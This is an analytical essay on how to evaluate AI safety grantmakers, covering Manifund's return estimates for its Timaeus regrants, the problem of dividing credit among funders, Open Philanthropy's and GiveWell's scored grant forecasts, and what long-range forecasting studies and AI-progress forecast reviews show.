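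The researchers' own account of a later Manifund project is far more informative about the research than a multiple of 53. Timaeus' *Final update and close-out (August 2026)* (2026) reports that the group asked for $670,000 in 2024 for four pieces of work and received $80,680. It did not build the planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour), though someone else completed a similar project using a closely related method. It also dropped a planned study of a technique for getting around models' safeguards. Work on evaluating models contributed to a project that the group never published, and some of the remaining ideas went into a paper funded by the UK institute. The fourth piece of work, on why training might favour deceptive models, led to a position paper and then to a paper at a major machine learning conference in 2026. This seems a decent result for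 12 percent of the money requested.

Funders also influence one another. Hoogland told Richardson that Manifund's public support let other funders see who was backing the work, and he was "pretty sure" that it played a significant role in later grants. Manifund thinks that public comments from Hubinger and Kidd probably helped Timaeus raise money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, the regrantors did more good than their $143,000 alone would have done, but the later money is weaker evidence that they were right, because a respected person's endorsement can also attract money to a bad project.

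The same problem arises among the four regrantors. Weinberg made an offer before Hubinger gave anything, so the other three did not all simply follow one expert. But Kidd cited Hubinger's endorsement and recent grant, and admitted not entirely understanding the research direction. Abramovitch wrote "I'm not equipped to judge" about the merits of the underlying theory, and put more weight on the quality of the researchers and how cheaply they worked. Relying on trusted people may well be a good way to choose, but it means that the four grants are not four independent assessments of the research. On this occasion, copying Hubinger would have done as well as Kidd and Abramovitch did.

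Manifund also chose the example after it knew the outcome. Its fundraising post for 2026 argues that with hits-based giving, a handful of good results is enough to "prove the value" of regranting. This is sound as a claim about the programme's total value if the estimate for the best grant is right and none of the others did serious harm. But it is poor evidence that regrantors choose well. Suppose each of the 201 projects had a 1 percent chance of a spectacular success, whoever picked it. The chance of at least one such success would be 87 percent, and Manifund could then have written the same post about it.

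A fairer test would add up what every project that Manifund's regrantors funded in 2023 raised later, and compare the results with those of early-stage grants that other funders made that year. A complete list of the Manifund projects is already public. Manifund instead had the AI model Claude rank its grants in retrospect, and included six of Claude's top eight among the "top hits" in its fundraising post.

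Manifund would like successful early donors to gain more influence over later grants, as successful investors do. This assumes that past success predicts future success, which researchers have found to some extent among venture investors. It would also change regrantors' incentives. In a disclosure on a different grant, Kidd noted that the success of funded projects probably helps determine whether a regrantor keeps the role. If success meant money raised, regrantors could improve their records by backing projects that large funders already like, or by promoting their own grantees to those funders.

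### Dividing the credit

Manifund's formula divides the credit for 2023 in proportion to money given. The four regrantors gave about 24 percent of that year's total, so they receive 24 percent of the $32 million. Of that, Abramovitch's $10,000 would receive about $530,000 in credit and Kidd's $20,000 about $1.1 million. The method is simple, and the shares add up to the whole, but it doesn't account for the order in which people gave. Hubinger's grant may have persuaded others to give, which would make it worth more per dollar than the grants that followed.

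An alternative is to ask what would have happened without each donor, but this can credit the donors with more than the whole project. If the project needed the full $125,000, it would have failed without Hubinger's money and also without Abramovitch's $10,000. Both could truthfully say that the project depended on them, and a funder that added their claims together would count it twice.

The counterfactual impact also looks smaller after accounting for the funders who were waiting. Richardson thought it "probable" that Timaeus would have raised its later money without Manifund. For the stake to be worth $5.2 million in counterfactual terms, there must be at least a 68 percent chance that none of the later success would have happened without the regrants. Anyone who agrees with Richardson must put that chance below 50 percent, which makes the counterfactual value less than $3.8 million, plus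 the value of Timaeus starting several months earlier. Those months may have been valuable, especially if AI is advancing quickly, but the 53-fold return does not measure their value.

Judging grantmakers by investment returns can also penalise a sensible decision to hold back. In 2023 Manifund noticed some "funding chicken", where regrantors waited for each other to fund projects they all liked. After the Survival and Flourishing Fund's large grant, Abramovitch ruled out further grants to Timaeus for the time being. This left money for projects with fewer backers, which is probably what a donor would want, but an investor who did the same would have missed a very profitable round.

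Manifund estimates a return of about 10 times for Apollo Research, whose earlier funding from other sources was about six times the regrantors' $335,000. This is based on Manifund's own estimate that Apollo's new company raised about $20 million in 2026. Investors hope for profits, so their money is partly a bet on what customers will pay for, and it is even less clear how that money should count towards the value of safety research.

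### Grants that Manifund thought fitted poorly

Richardson's review is more useful than the return calculation in one respect, because it covers disappointing choices as well as favourites. The favourites were Timaeus, $37,000 for the newsletter ChinaTalk, and $9,000 for a survey of AI safety research. Richardson also picked three grants that seemed less suited to regranting:

- Leopold Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to the research organisation Epoch AI for a new benchmark. The details were confidential, Epoch already had large funders, and Richardson worried that the benchmark might speed up AI capabilities.
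- Dan Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a publishing project at the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs. Richardson thought that donors who wanted to support that organisation could do so directly.
- Adam Gleave, previously a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, gave $100,000 to SaferAI, which works on AI risk management. Richardson feared that it was growing too fast for its leaders' experience.

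These three grants total $550,000, nearly three times the $189,000 that went to the favourites. Readers who saw only the list of successes would misjudge where the money went.

Manifund's criticism was that other funders could have made the grants, so regranting added little. Chen, who edited the review, stressed that Manifund was not calling the grants bad. Judging grants this way is closer to measuring counterfactual impact than the 53-fold return is, but the verdicts were also easy to dispute. Gleave replied that SaferAI could not take Open Philanthropy's money, which limited its other options. Regrantors are supposed to fill such gaps. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old, and suggested that Manifund look instead at a similar earlier grant of $190,000 for the WMDP benchmark, a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge. A year later Manifund included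 WMDP among its top hits, as the standard benchmark for research on making models forget dangerous information.

By Manifund's own account, a large grant from a single busy regrantor can turn out well, even though the review treated this as a warning sign. Richardson, who had recently joined Manifund, described the review as "low-confidence, hot takes". Six hand-picked grants also cannot show how reliable the warning signs are.

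### Coefficient Giving's early grant to MATS

Coefficient Giving has used an early success in much the same way. Under the heading "Early bets compound", its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to the programme that became MATS. The programme was then a side project of some students connected with Stanford, and its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, admits 4 to 7 percent of applicants, and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full time in AI safety and security.

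These figures are better evidence than money raised, because the programme exists to train people for such work. But they don't show how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, and a programme that rejects more than nine in ten applicants can choose people who were already likely to do so. The letter discloses that the chief executive's wife joined MATS in December 2025, which is another reason to want an outside assessment.

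Credit for MATS also overlaps with credit for Timaeus. Hoogland was a MATS scholar and met Hubinger, who was a mentor there, so Coefficient Giving could trace part of Timaeus's success to its $250,000 for MATS. Manifund traces that success to $143,000 from its regrantors. If each funder claimed full credit, the same research would appear to justify the spending on both programmes.

The letter presents MATS as typical of grantees that became important without looking that way at first. Its author chose it from the grantees that became important, and many others must have looked equally unpromising in 2019 and never became important. The odds that the organisation's staff gave each grantee at the time would show whether they could tell the two groups apart.

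## Open Philanthropy's scored predictions about its grants

Coefficient Giving's staff have recorded odds of this kind since early 2016, when the organisation was called Open Philanthropy. According to Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts*, it wanted to make explicit the predictions implicit in its decisions and later check their accuracy. Javier Prieto's *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (2022) reports the results for the whole organisation.

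### From write-up to calibration chart

When Open Philanthropy investigators recommend a grant, they write an internal case for it. The write-up has an optional section for predictions, with a suggestion to look for expectations or worries elsewhere in the write-up that could be turned into predictions. Each prediction has a probability, an event and a date, such as a 70 percent chance that the grantee will reach its first milestone within a year. Write-ups typically contain three to eight predictions, and Open Philanthropy averaged about one prediction per $1 million granted.

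If the organisation approves the grant, the predictions go into a database. Investigators usually score them when the grant comes up for renewal, because they are already finding out how it went. If the grant is not renewed, the investigator scores the predictions after they come due. Investigators mark each prediction true, false or not assessed.

Investigators can then see their own calibration charts, which group their predictions by stated probability and show how often the events in each group happened. If events given a 65 to 75 percent chance happened only 40 percent of the time, the investigator is overconfident in that range. A bar around each result shows its uncertainty and shrinks as the investigator makes more predictions.

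Muehlhauser gave the reasons for making these forecasts in an internal document that Prieto quotes. One is that "seems likely" could mean a 55 percent chance or a 90 percent chance. Another is that the organisation may never know whether its grant caused a success but can at least check whether the events it predicted took place, so the forecasts were partly a substitute for measuring impact.

### The Brier score

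A common measure of accuracy for such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes:

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Here n is the number of predictions, pᵢ is the forecast probability of event i, and yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A 70 percent forecast adds (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 to the sum if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is always certain and right gets 0, and one who says 50 percent every time gets 0.25 whatever happens.

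The score combines calibration with resolution, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from events that do not. To measure the two separately, an evaluator sorts the predictions into groups with similar probabilities and splits the score into three parts:

BS ≈ Σ (nₖ/n)(pₖ − rₖ)² − Σ (nₖ/n)(rₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

Group k contains nₖ predictions with an average stated probability of pₖ, and a share rₖ of them came true. The base rate b is the share of all predictions that came true. The first term is miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The second is resolution, which is large when the groups' actual frequencies are far from the base rate. The third is the uncertainty in the events, which equals the score of someone who always forecasts the base rate. The split is exact if all the predictions in a group have the same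 stated probability.

Suppose Ines, Tom and a third selector, Mara, forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Ines gives every event a 50 percent chance. Tom gives 80 percent to five events, four of which happen, and 20 percent to the other five, one of which happens. Mara groups the events as Tom does, but gives 100 percent where he gives 80 and 0 percent where he gives 20.

| | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
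|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tom | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Mara | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Ines is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts would not help anyone choose among the ten. Mara tells likely events from unlikely ones as well as Tom does, and a colleague who knew her habits could correct her forecasts by reading her 100 percent as 80 and her 0 percent as 20. Nobody could correct Ines's forecasts this way. Resolution is therefore the more interesting part when judging a selector.

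Resolution is probably also harder to learn than calibration. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) cites a training firm's report that 80 percent of people became perfectly calibrated on trivia questions after a few hours of practice. He found it plausible that resolution depends more on knowing the subject, though research on this was limited.

### The results as of March 2022

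By 16 March 2022, staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring. Investigators had marked 382 of these true and 361 false, a total of 743. Open Philanthropy published the counts for each range of probabilities, which give these frequencies:

| Stated probability | Predictions | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
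| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

The predictions were well calibrated overall. The clear exception was the group given the highest probabilities, where only five of the eight events happened. With so few predictions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35 to 83 percent. Still, if each event had independently had a 95 percent chance of happening, the chance that three or more would not happen would be below 1 percent. Events given less than a 20 percent chance happened somewhat more often than forecast, which also suggests some overconfidence.

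The three parts of the score appear in the slides for a talk that June, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (Prieto, 2022):

0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217.

The miscalibration of 0.004 is close to the lowest anyone could expect, because with this many predictions even perfectly calibrated forecasters would score about 0.002 by chance. Removing all the miscalibration would improve the overall score only to 0.213.

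Resolution was 0.037 out of a possible 0.25, so the forecasts separated successes from failures only weakly. A forecaster could get the same figure by sorting events into two equal groups, if 69 percent of the events in one group happened and 31 percent in the other. Sorting research proposals that well by whether they would lead to breakthroughs would still be very useful to a funder.

About two thirds of the resolution came from a minority of the predictions, the 159 that gave an event a 30 percent chance or less and the 41 that gave it 80 to 90 percent. Investigators made another 324 predictions between 50 and 80 percent, but within that range, events given a higher probability happened only slightly more often. Those given 50 to 60 percent happened 64 percent of the time, and those given 70 to 80 percent happened 69 percent of the time.

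For comparison, Prieto gives a score of 0.21 for untrained first-year participants in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, and 0.150 for the community on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The comparison is loose because the questions were very different, and because both projects average a forecast over time as people update it, while Open Philanthropy's investigators forecast only once.

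Prieto also reports in the slides that accuracy did not seem to be improving over time, although improving it was one of the reasons for making forecasts. About a quarter of the predictions scored worse than a guess of 50 percent would have.

These figures pool predictions from many investigators, and one person's record would be much noisier. If an investigator had 50 scored predictions spread over the same ten groups, chance alone would produce an apparent resolution of about 0.045, which is more than the whole organisation achieved. Two or three wider groups would reduce this problem, but an evaluator would have to choose them before looking at the results.

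### Investigators who score themselves

The person who writes a prediction usually also scores it, because that person is the organisation's main contact with the grantee. Prieto acknowledges that investigators may unknowingly choose events that are easy to predict or resolve ambiguous cases in their own favour. If they had given a 70 percent chance to about 60 events that didn't happen and then marked them true, those errors would account for the entire advantage of the 743 predictions over a score of 0.25. There is no direct evidence that they did this, and they marked three of their eight most confident predictions as failures.

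Outside scorers would be an obvious remedy, but Prieto saw several difficulties: much of the information is confidential, the predictions are so detailed that outsiders would need a lot of background from the investigators, and demanding questions could harm relations with grantees. These seem like reasons to have outsiders check only a small random sample, which would still give an idea of how large the bias is.

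The choice of questions is as much of a problem as the scoring. An investigator who predicts only near-certainties, each with a 95 percent chance, will score about 0.05 without any special insight. Another who forecasts only the outcomes that seem most uncertain may score close to 0.25 despite knowing far more about the grants. About a third of Open Philanthropy's scored predictions lay between 40 and 60 percent, so its low resolution may partly reflect hard questions. To compare two selectors, an evaluator would need to have them forecast the same events, preferably ones that somebody else had chosen.

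Results were also missing for 487 overdue predictions, mostly because they concerned active grants that the organisation might renew, and investigators wait until the renewal to score them. Such grants may well be going better than average. If the overdue predictions had an average Brier score of 0.30, including them would bring the overall average to 0.25. But 0.30 is a bad score for a group of roughly calibrated forecasters, so the missing predictions probably would not remove the whole advantage, although they could change its size.

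Investigators looked at another 115 predictions but did not score them, because some were too vague, some would have taken too long to check, and others depended on a condition that was never met. Predictions about research quality are probably more often vague or slow to check than predictions about hiring. If so, the scored set under-represents the outcomes that matter most for choosing research.

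Investigators made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes. Muehlhauser explains the low resolution by saying that people can become well calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but have to gather and weigh evidence to separate likely events from unlikely ones. If this is right, a low score is only weak evidence of poor judgment, since an investigator may think hard about whether to make a grant and very little about the forecast. Prieto was unsure that better forecasts would be worth the extra time.

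Using the scores to reward people would make all of these problems worse. In the slides, Prieto reports being "very scared of Goodhart's Law", which says that a measure tends to stop working once people have a reason to aim for it. An investigator who uses a calibration chart for private feedback gains little by gaming it. If a donor set budgets by Brier score, investigators could raise their budgets by making easy predictions and scoring them generously.

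### Why longer forecasts were no less accurate

Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon, but the range of horizons was limited. About half of all the predictions covered two years or less, and only 13 percent covered four years or more.

Prieto suggests that investigators avoid long-range questions that look too uncertain, but will answer hard short-range ones because they already have most of the information. The remaining long-range questions would then be unusually easy. Other forecasting records fit this explanation. On PredictionBook, a site where users choose what to forecast, scores tend to improve as the horizon lengthens. In the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers chose the questions, accuracy fell at longer horizons. It fell less clearly on Metaculus, where members write most of the questions but anyone can answer them.

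Calendar time may also be a poor measure of how hard a prediction is. A research project's chance of producing a certain finding depends mainly on the steps involved, and a year's delay may not make the finding any harder to predict. Either way, the result does not show that investigators could forecast the distant value of research as well as they forecast next year's hiring. Different evidence is needed to tell whether accuracy on short-term forecasts predicts accuracy on long-term ones.

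### Hiring, milestones and renewals

Prieto lists seven examples of predictions. Two are about a grantee's staff, such as a 70 percent chance that it will have people working in at least two European countries besides the UK. Two are about what a grantee will deliver, including new commitments by companies to stop using caged hens. One gives an 80 percent chance that Open Philanthropy will want to renew the grant. Another is about whether anyone will run a trial that deliberately exposes volunteers to COVID-19. Only the last is directly about the quality of the work, and it gives a 75 percent chance that a trusted expert will think the work "very good" after two years. The examples are illustrations, not a random sample, but the prompt would tend to produce similar questions because it calls for yes-or-no events with a date.

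Open Philanthropy (2016) made a similar forecast about an early alignment grant, which gave about $5.6 million over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It recorded a 50 percent chance that after two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of its technical advisers. A 50 percent forecast adds 0.25 to the sum of squared errors whether or not it comes true. If this one did not, the score would not distinguish a centre that did poor research from one that did excellent research on $1.5 million a year.

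Open Philanthropy's public page for a 2017 grant, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms*, has no numerical forecast. The organisation gave $2.4 million for safety research by Yoshua Bengio and others, and wrote that it would be likely to renew if its technical advisers and others in the field thought the research was going well. It would probably not renew if half or more of the money went to directions it did not find promising. Some of the advisers already had reservations about the research plan. An investigator who predicts renewal in such a case has to predict the funder's later opinions, which could be quite predictable even if the funder is consistently wrong about research.

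Expert review would come closer to measuring the value of the work. When Open Philanthropy considered a grant to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on the theory of alignment, it found the research "especially difficult to evaluate" and arranged a review of five of the institute's best results. An investigator could forecast the verdict of such a review. But the verdict would still be an opinion, and people who disagree about alignment would disagree about which experts to ask. Peer prediction is meant to score judgments without such a verdict.

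Suppose an investigator does forecast what matters, and one in ten grants becomes a hit, as in hits-based giving. If the investigator predicts 10 percent for every grant, the expected Brier score is 0.09, which looks excellent next to 0.217 but requires no ability to tell the grants apart. Suppose a second investigator can divide the same grants into a half with a 20 percent chance each and a half with no chance. A funder who backed only the better half would get twice as many hits for its money, yet the second investigator's expected score is 0.08, only 0.01 better. The Brier score also treats all hits as equally large. Prieto notes that good foresight does not amount to good decisions, partly because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance.

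The forecasts also leave out grants that investigators decided against, because a prediction enters the database only after approval. Excellent resolution shows that an investigator could tell which funded projects would meet their targets, but not that those projects were better than the rejected ones. Open Philanthropy could have asked for a few predictions about each serious proposal it turned down, then scored the predictions for projects that went ahead with other funders' money.

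Scoring predictions about grants can still be useful. An investigator who cannot predict whether a research group will hire anyone is probably missing something about the group, and a record of confident predictions that turned out wrong would be a warning. Prieto wondered whether investigators should spend less time on predictions about single grants and more on broad questions of strategy. For alignment, those might include whether a line of research will still work on more capable models, which matters more for choosing between research directions than whether a group meets a hiring target.

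### AI grants, and the years since 2022

Open Philanthropy's published accuracy figures combine grants in many fields, from farm animal welfare to criminal justice, and it does not appear to have released figures for AI grants alone. Prieto reports that three quarters of the focus areas had Brier scores below 0.25, so about a quarter did no better than someone who always predicts 50 percent. Prieto does not say which areas these were, so AI could be in either group.

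Predictions about AI grants may be less accurate than the average. In an analysis on Coefficient Giving's website of public forecasts about AI progress, Prieto cites Metaculus's finding that its community did significantly better than chance on 152 AI questions, but worse than on the site's questions as a whole. This is only weak evidence, because those questions were about the technology rather than grants.

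The organisation also does not seem to have published newer results of its own. Benjamin Tereick (2024) wrote in *New Grantmaking Program* that a forecasting team now ran the internal process and would occasionally publish findings from it, citing the 2022 report as the example. The organisation closed its Forecasting Fund in March 2026, although Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make predictions about their grants.

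Open Philanthropy must have far more data by now. In March 2022, 1,448 predictions were not yet due, and most will have come due since, because few covered four years or more. The 2022 results also predate the rapid growth in its AI grants, and many of the people now choosing those grants had no record to score at the time. An update that reported AI grants separately, with the number of investigators and the kinds of question, would take little new research.

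### GiveWell's 198 forecasts

GiveWell, which mainly recommends grants for health programmes in poor countries, has also checked its own forecasts. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Events that GiveWell's researchers thought unlikely happened slightly more often than predicted, and events they thought likely happened slightly less often. In the 10 to 20 percent range, for instance, the average forecast was 17 percent and 25 percent of the events happened. Open Philanthropy's forecasts showed the same mild overconfidence. GiveWell called its score reasonable but gave no Brier score or resolution, so the article doesn't show which organisation was better at separating successes from failures.

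GiveWell's researchers thought they had learned more from the forecasts they could not score than from those they could. In January 2022 they gave a 60 percent chance that, by April 2023, their best estimate of a water treatment programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level. They could not score this forecast because they lacked enough new data to update the estimate by then. They also noticed that they and their grantees often underestimated how long things would take. Alignment researchers may well make the same mistake in their plans, and a funder could check this without judging the quality of the research.

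Outsiders can check more of GiveWell's work because it publishes forecasts on its grant pages. It also put some questions on Metaculus, where the public could make its own forecasts. Metaculus and other contributors offered $2,250 in prizes for useful comments. If an alignment funder posted its non-confidential questions there, an evaluator could see whether its investigators knew more about their grants than interested outsiders did.

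GiveWell has since gone beyond scoring separate predictions and now reviews whole grants. *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* (2025) describes how it compares a grant's results with what it originally expected, usually two to three years after making the grant. Twelve days after publishing the first reviews, GiveWell found an error in its impact estimates for one programme and corrected them. GiveWell can use these reviews to assess how much good a grant did, as well as whether the grantee met its targets, because it estimates cost-effectiveness before approving a grant. An alignment funder could copy the public forecasts fairly easily, but to copy the reviews it would first need an agreed unit for the value of research.

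## Whether a short-term forecasting record says anything about the long term

Most of the forecasts that Open Philanthropy and GiveWell have scored covered only the next few years. A donor who uses such a record to choose a selector has to assume that people who forecast well over one or two years also forecast well over ten or more. The value of the record depends on how strongly the two skills are correlated. If the correlation is 0.2, someone one standard deviation better than average at short-term forecasts will typically be only about 0.2 standard deviations better at long-term ones.

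The research agenda *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) suggested finding out whether short-term and long-term calibration are correlated. To measure this directly, a researcher needs people who have made many forecasts of both kinds and must then wait for the outcomes.

### Learning from old forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at forecasts made decades earlier rather than waiting for new ones to resolve. He searched for studies that had checked large numbers of forecasts of ten years or more, found a few, and commissioned another. His main finding was that it is difficult to learn much of value from these studies.

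Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Others were precise but hard to check. A 1967 forecast was that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or over in 2000. The researchers who checked it found two sources with substantially different figures for the actual number.

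Forecasters also rarely stated how confident they were, which makes their success rates hard to interpret. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a 2013 study by Fye and coworkers, who judged 38 to 39 percent of technology forecasts successful at horizons of up to 10 years, but only 14 percent at longer ones. The drop may not mean that forecasters were less skilled at long range. They would have been perfectly calibrated if they had given each long-range event a 14 percent chance, and badly overconfident if they had given each a 90 percent chance. The long-range forecasts may also have been about harder subjects, and Muehlhauser did not find the study's baseline for comparison convincing.

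Muehlhauser also thought that past forecasters often had little reason to try hard, since few exercises included a plan to check the results. Even a very good study might not apply to grantmaking. Open Philanthropy's staff write their own questions, often imprecisely, because the factors that matter most to a grant are nearly impossible to state precisely. They rarely have a base rate, though many have had calibration training. Muehlhauser planned to keep making long-range forecasts and eventually learn from those. The organisation began recording forecasts in 2016, so any ten-year ones came due in 2026 at the earliest.

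### Nuclear weapons and borders after 25 years

In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 people to estimate the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 people to do the same and also to estimate the chance that various borders would change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored both sets of forecasts after the 25 years were up, in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

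The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. The base-rate rule always forecasts the rate at which such changes turned out to happen, which nobody could have known at the time.

| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base-rate rule | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
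| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base-rate rule | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons forecast more accurately than well-educated non-specialists at every horizon, and their accuracy fell more slowly as the horizon lengthened. In 25-year forecasts, they gave changes that happened an average probability of 72 percent, compared with 52 percent from non-specialists. They gave changes that did not happen 9 percent, compared with 13 percent. Nearly all of their advantage was in resolution, with little difference in calibration. Specialists had no advantage in forecasts about borders.

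The nuclear result is encouraging for donors because the group that was ahead at 5 years was still ahead at 25, but the horizons overlap. A country that declared itself a nuclear power within 5 years also counts as a change at 10 and 25 years, as Pakistan did for the 1997 group. Of the five changes that counted at 25 years, four had already counted at 10. The long-range scores therefore depend largely on the same few events as the shorter-range ones. The result also compares groups, so it is little evidence of whether the individuals with the best 5-year scores had the best 25-year scores.

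Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and that the samples were small. The forecasters worked quickly, at about one country a minute. The paper suggests that specialists did better on nuclear weapons because scientists understand how to build a bomb much better than they understand why borders move. Alignment seems more like borders in this respect, because its experts disagree so much about what counts as progress, although parts of it may be more predictable.

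Rare events also make short-term records unreliable. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave an 11 percent chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within 25 years, and the non-specialists gave 18 percent. None was used, so the specialists scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). Similarly, if the value of research is heavy-tailed, a selector who expects modest results from every project could have an excellent record until a project succeeds on a very large scale.

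### The existential risk tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a more recent project that covers AI directly. The institute brought together 169 people between June and October 2022 to forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI, climate change or pandemics, and the others were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range questions. The tournament had 172 questions, with horizons from a few years to the end of the century, and 38 had answers by mid-2025.

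On those 38, superforecasters and specialists answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than picking the most accurate group would have. Individual superforecasters and specialists easily beat educated members of the public, but they did not beat a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend.

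Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
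| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The specialists gave these outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did, but still thought them unlikely. All four outcomes depended on how fast the same technology improved, so they are closer to one surprise than to four independent ones.

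The institute also compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their views on risks up to 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. The comparison used participants' beliefs about the long term because nobody can yet score whether those beliefs were right. A donor would have had some reason to trust a view shared by the most accurate participants, but they did not share one. The result does not show that short-term accuracy is useless, because scores based on 38 questions are noisy and noise pulls a correlation towards zero.

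The short-term questions may also have been the wrong ones for judging long-term forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. When two people disagree about 2100 but expect the same things by 2025, the events of 2025 cannot show which of them is right. Similarly, two selectors with opposite views on alignment might both predict next year's hires and papers very well, and their equal scores would not help decide whose research directions to fund.

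One remedy is to look for short-term questions on which the two sides disagree. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12 percent. They worked together to find questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. A funder could still use the same procedure with selectors who disagree about a research direction, which would make their forecasting records more informative.

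The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The institute can then compare the same people's accuracy over about three years with their accuracy over about eight, which would test at least part of what the donor has to assume.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it less, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that someone would have done pretty well by assuming that what the leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months.

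Many of the forecasts came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Benjamin Todd, a panel member who writes about AI, expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panellists', but models had already reached 40 percent by the end of 2025, and they reached 94 percent by September 2026. The largest miss was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems.

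Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, mainly about geopolitics. Most of these AI questions were also short-range, but the subject was different. A donor should therefore consider whether a selector's record covers the right subject as well as a long enough period. A record of predicting hires and milestones may be weak evidence that someone can predict which research ideas will work, even over a single year.

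Todd's ranking is weaker evidence of skill than it may look. Most of the forecasts depended on whether AI would keep improving at the faster pace that began in 2024, and people who expect fast progress in everything would have done well in this period and badly in a slow one. Company leaders also have a commercial reason to predict fast progress. A forecast that something will take decades can turn out too slow at any time, but too fast only after the date has passed, so any early count will tend to find too many underestimates. Todd does include some forecasts that held up, such as little effect on employment so far, and a personal forecast of $225 billion in annual revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high.

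Other reviews found smaller or opposite errors. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median survey forecast was a FrontierMath score of 40 percent at the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The survey underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that AI had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace they predicted, an estimate they later revised to about 75 percent.

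In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it hopes to identify the panel's most accurate members and see what they believe about other topics. This seems worth doing, though the tournament suggests that those members may disagree with each other.

### Forecasting what a donation would change

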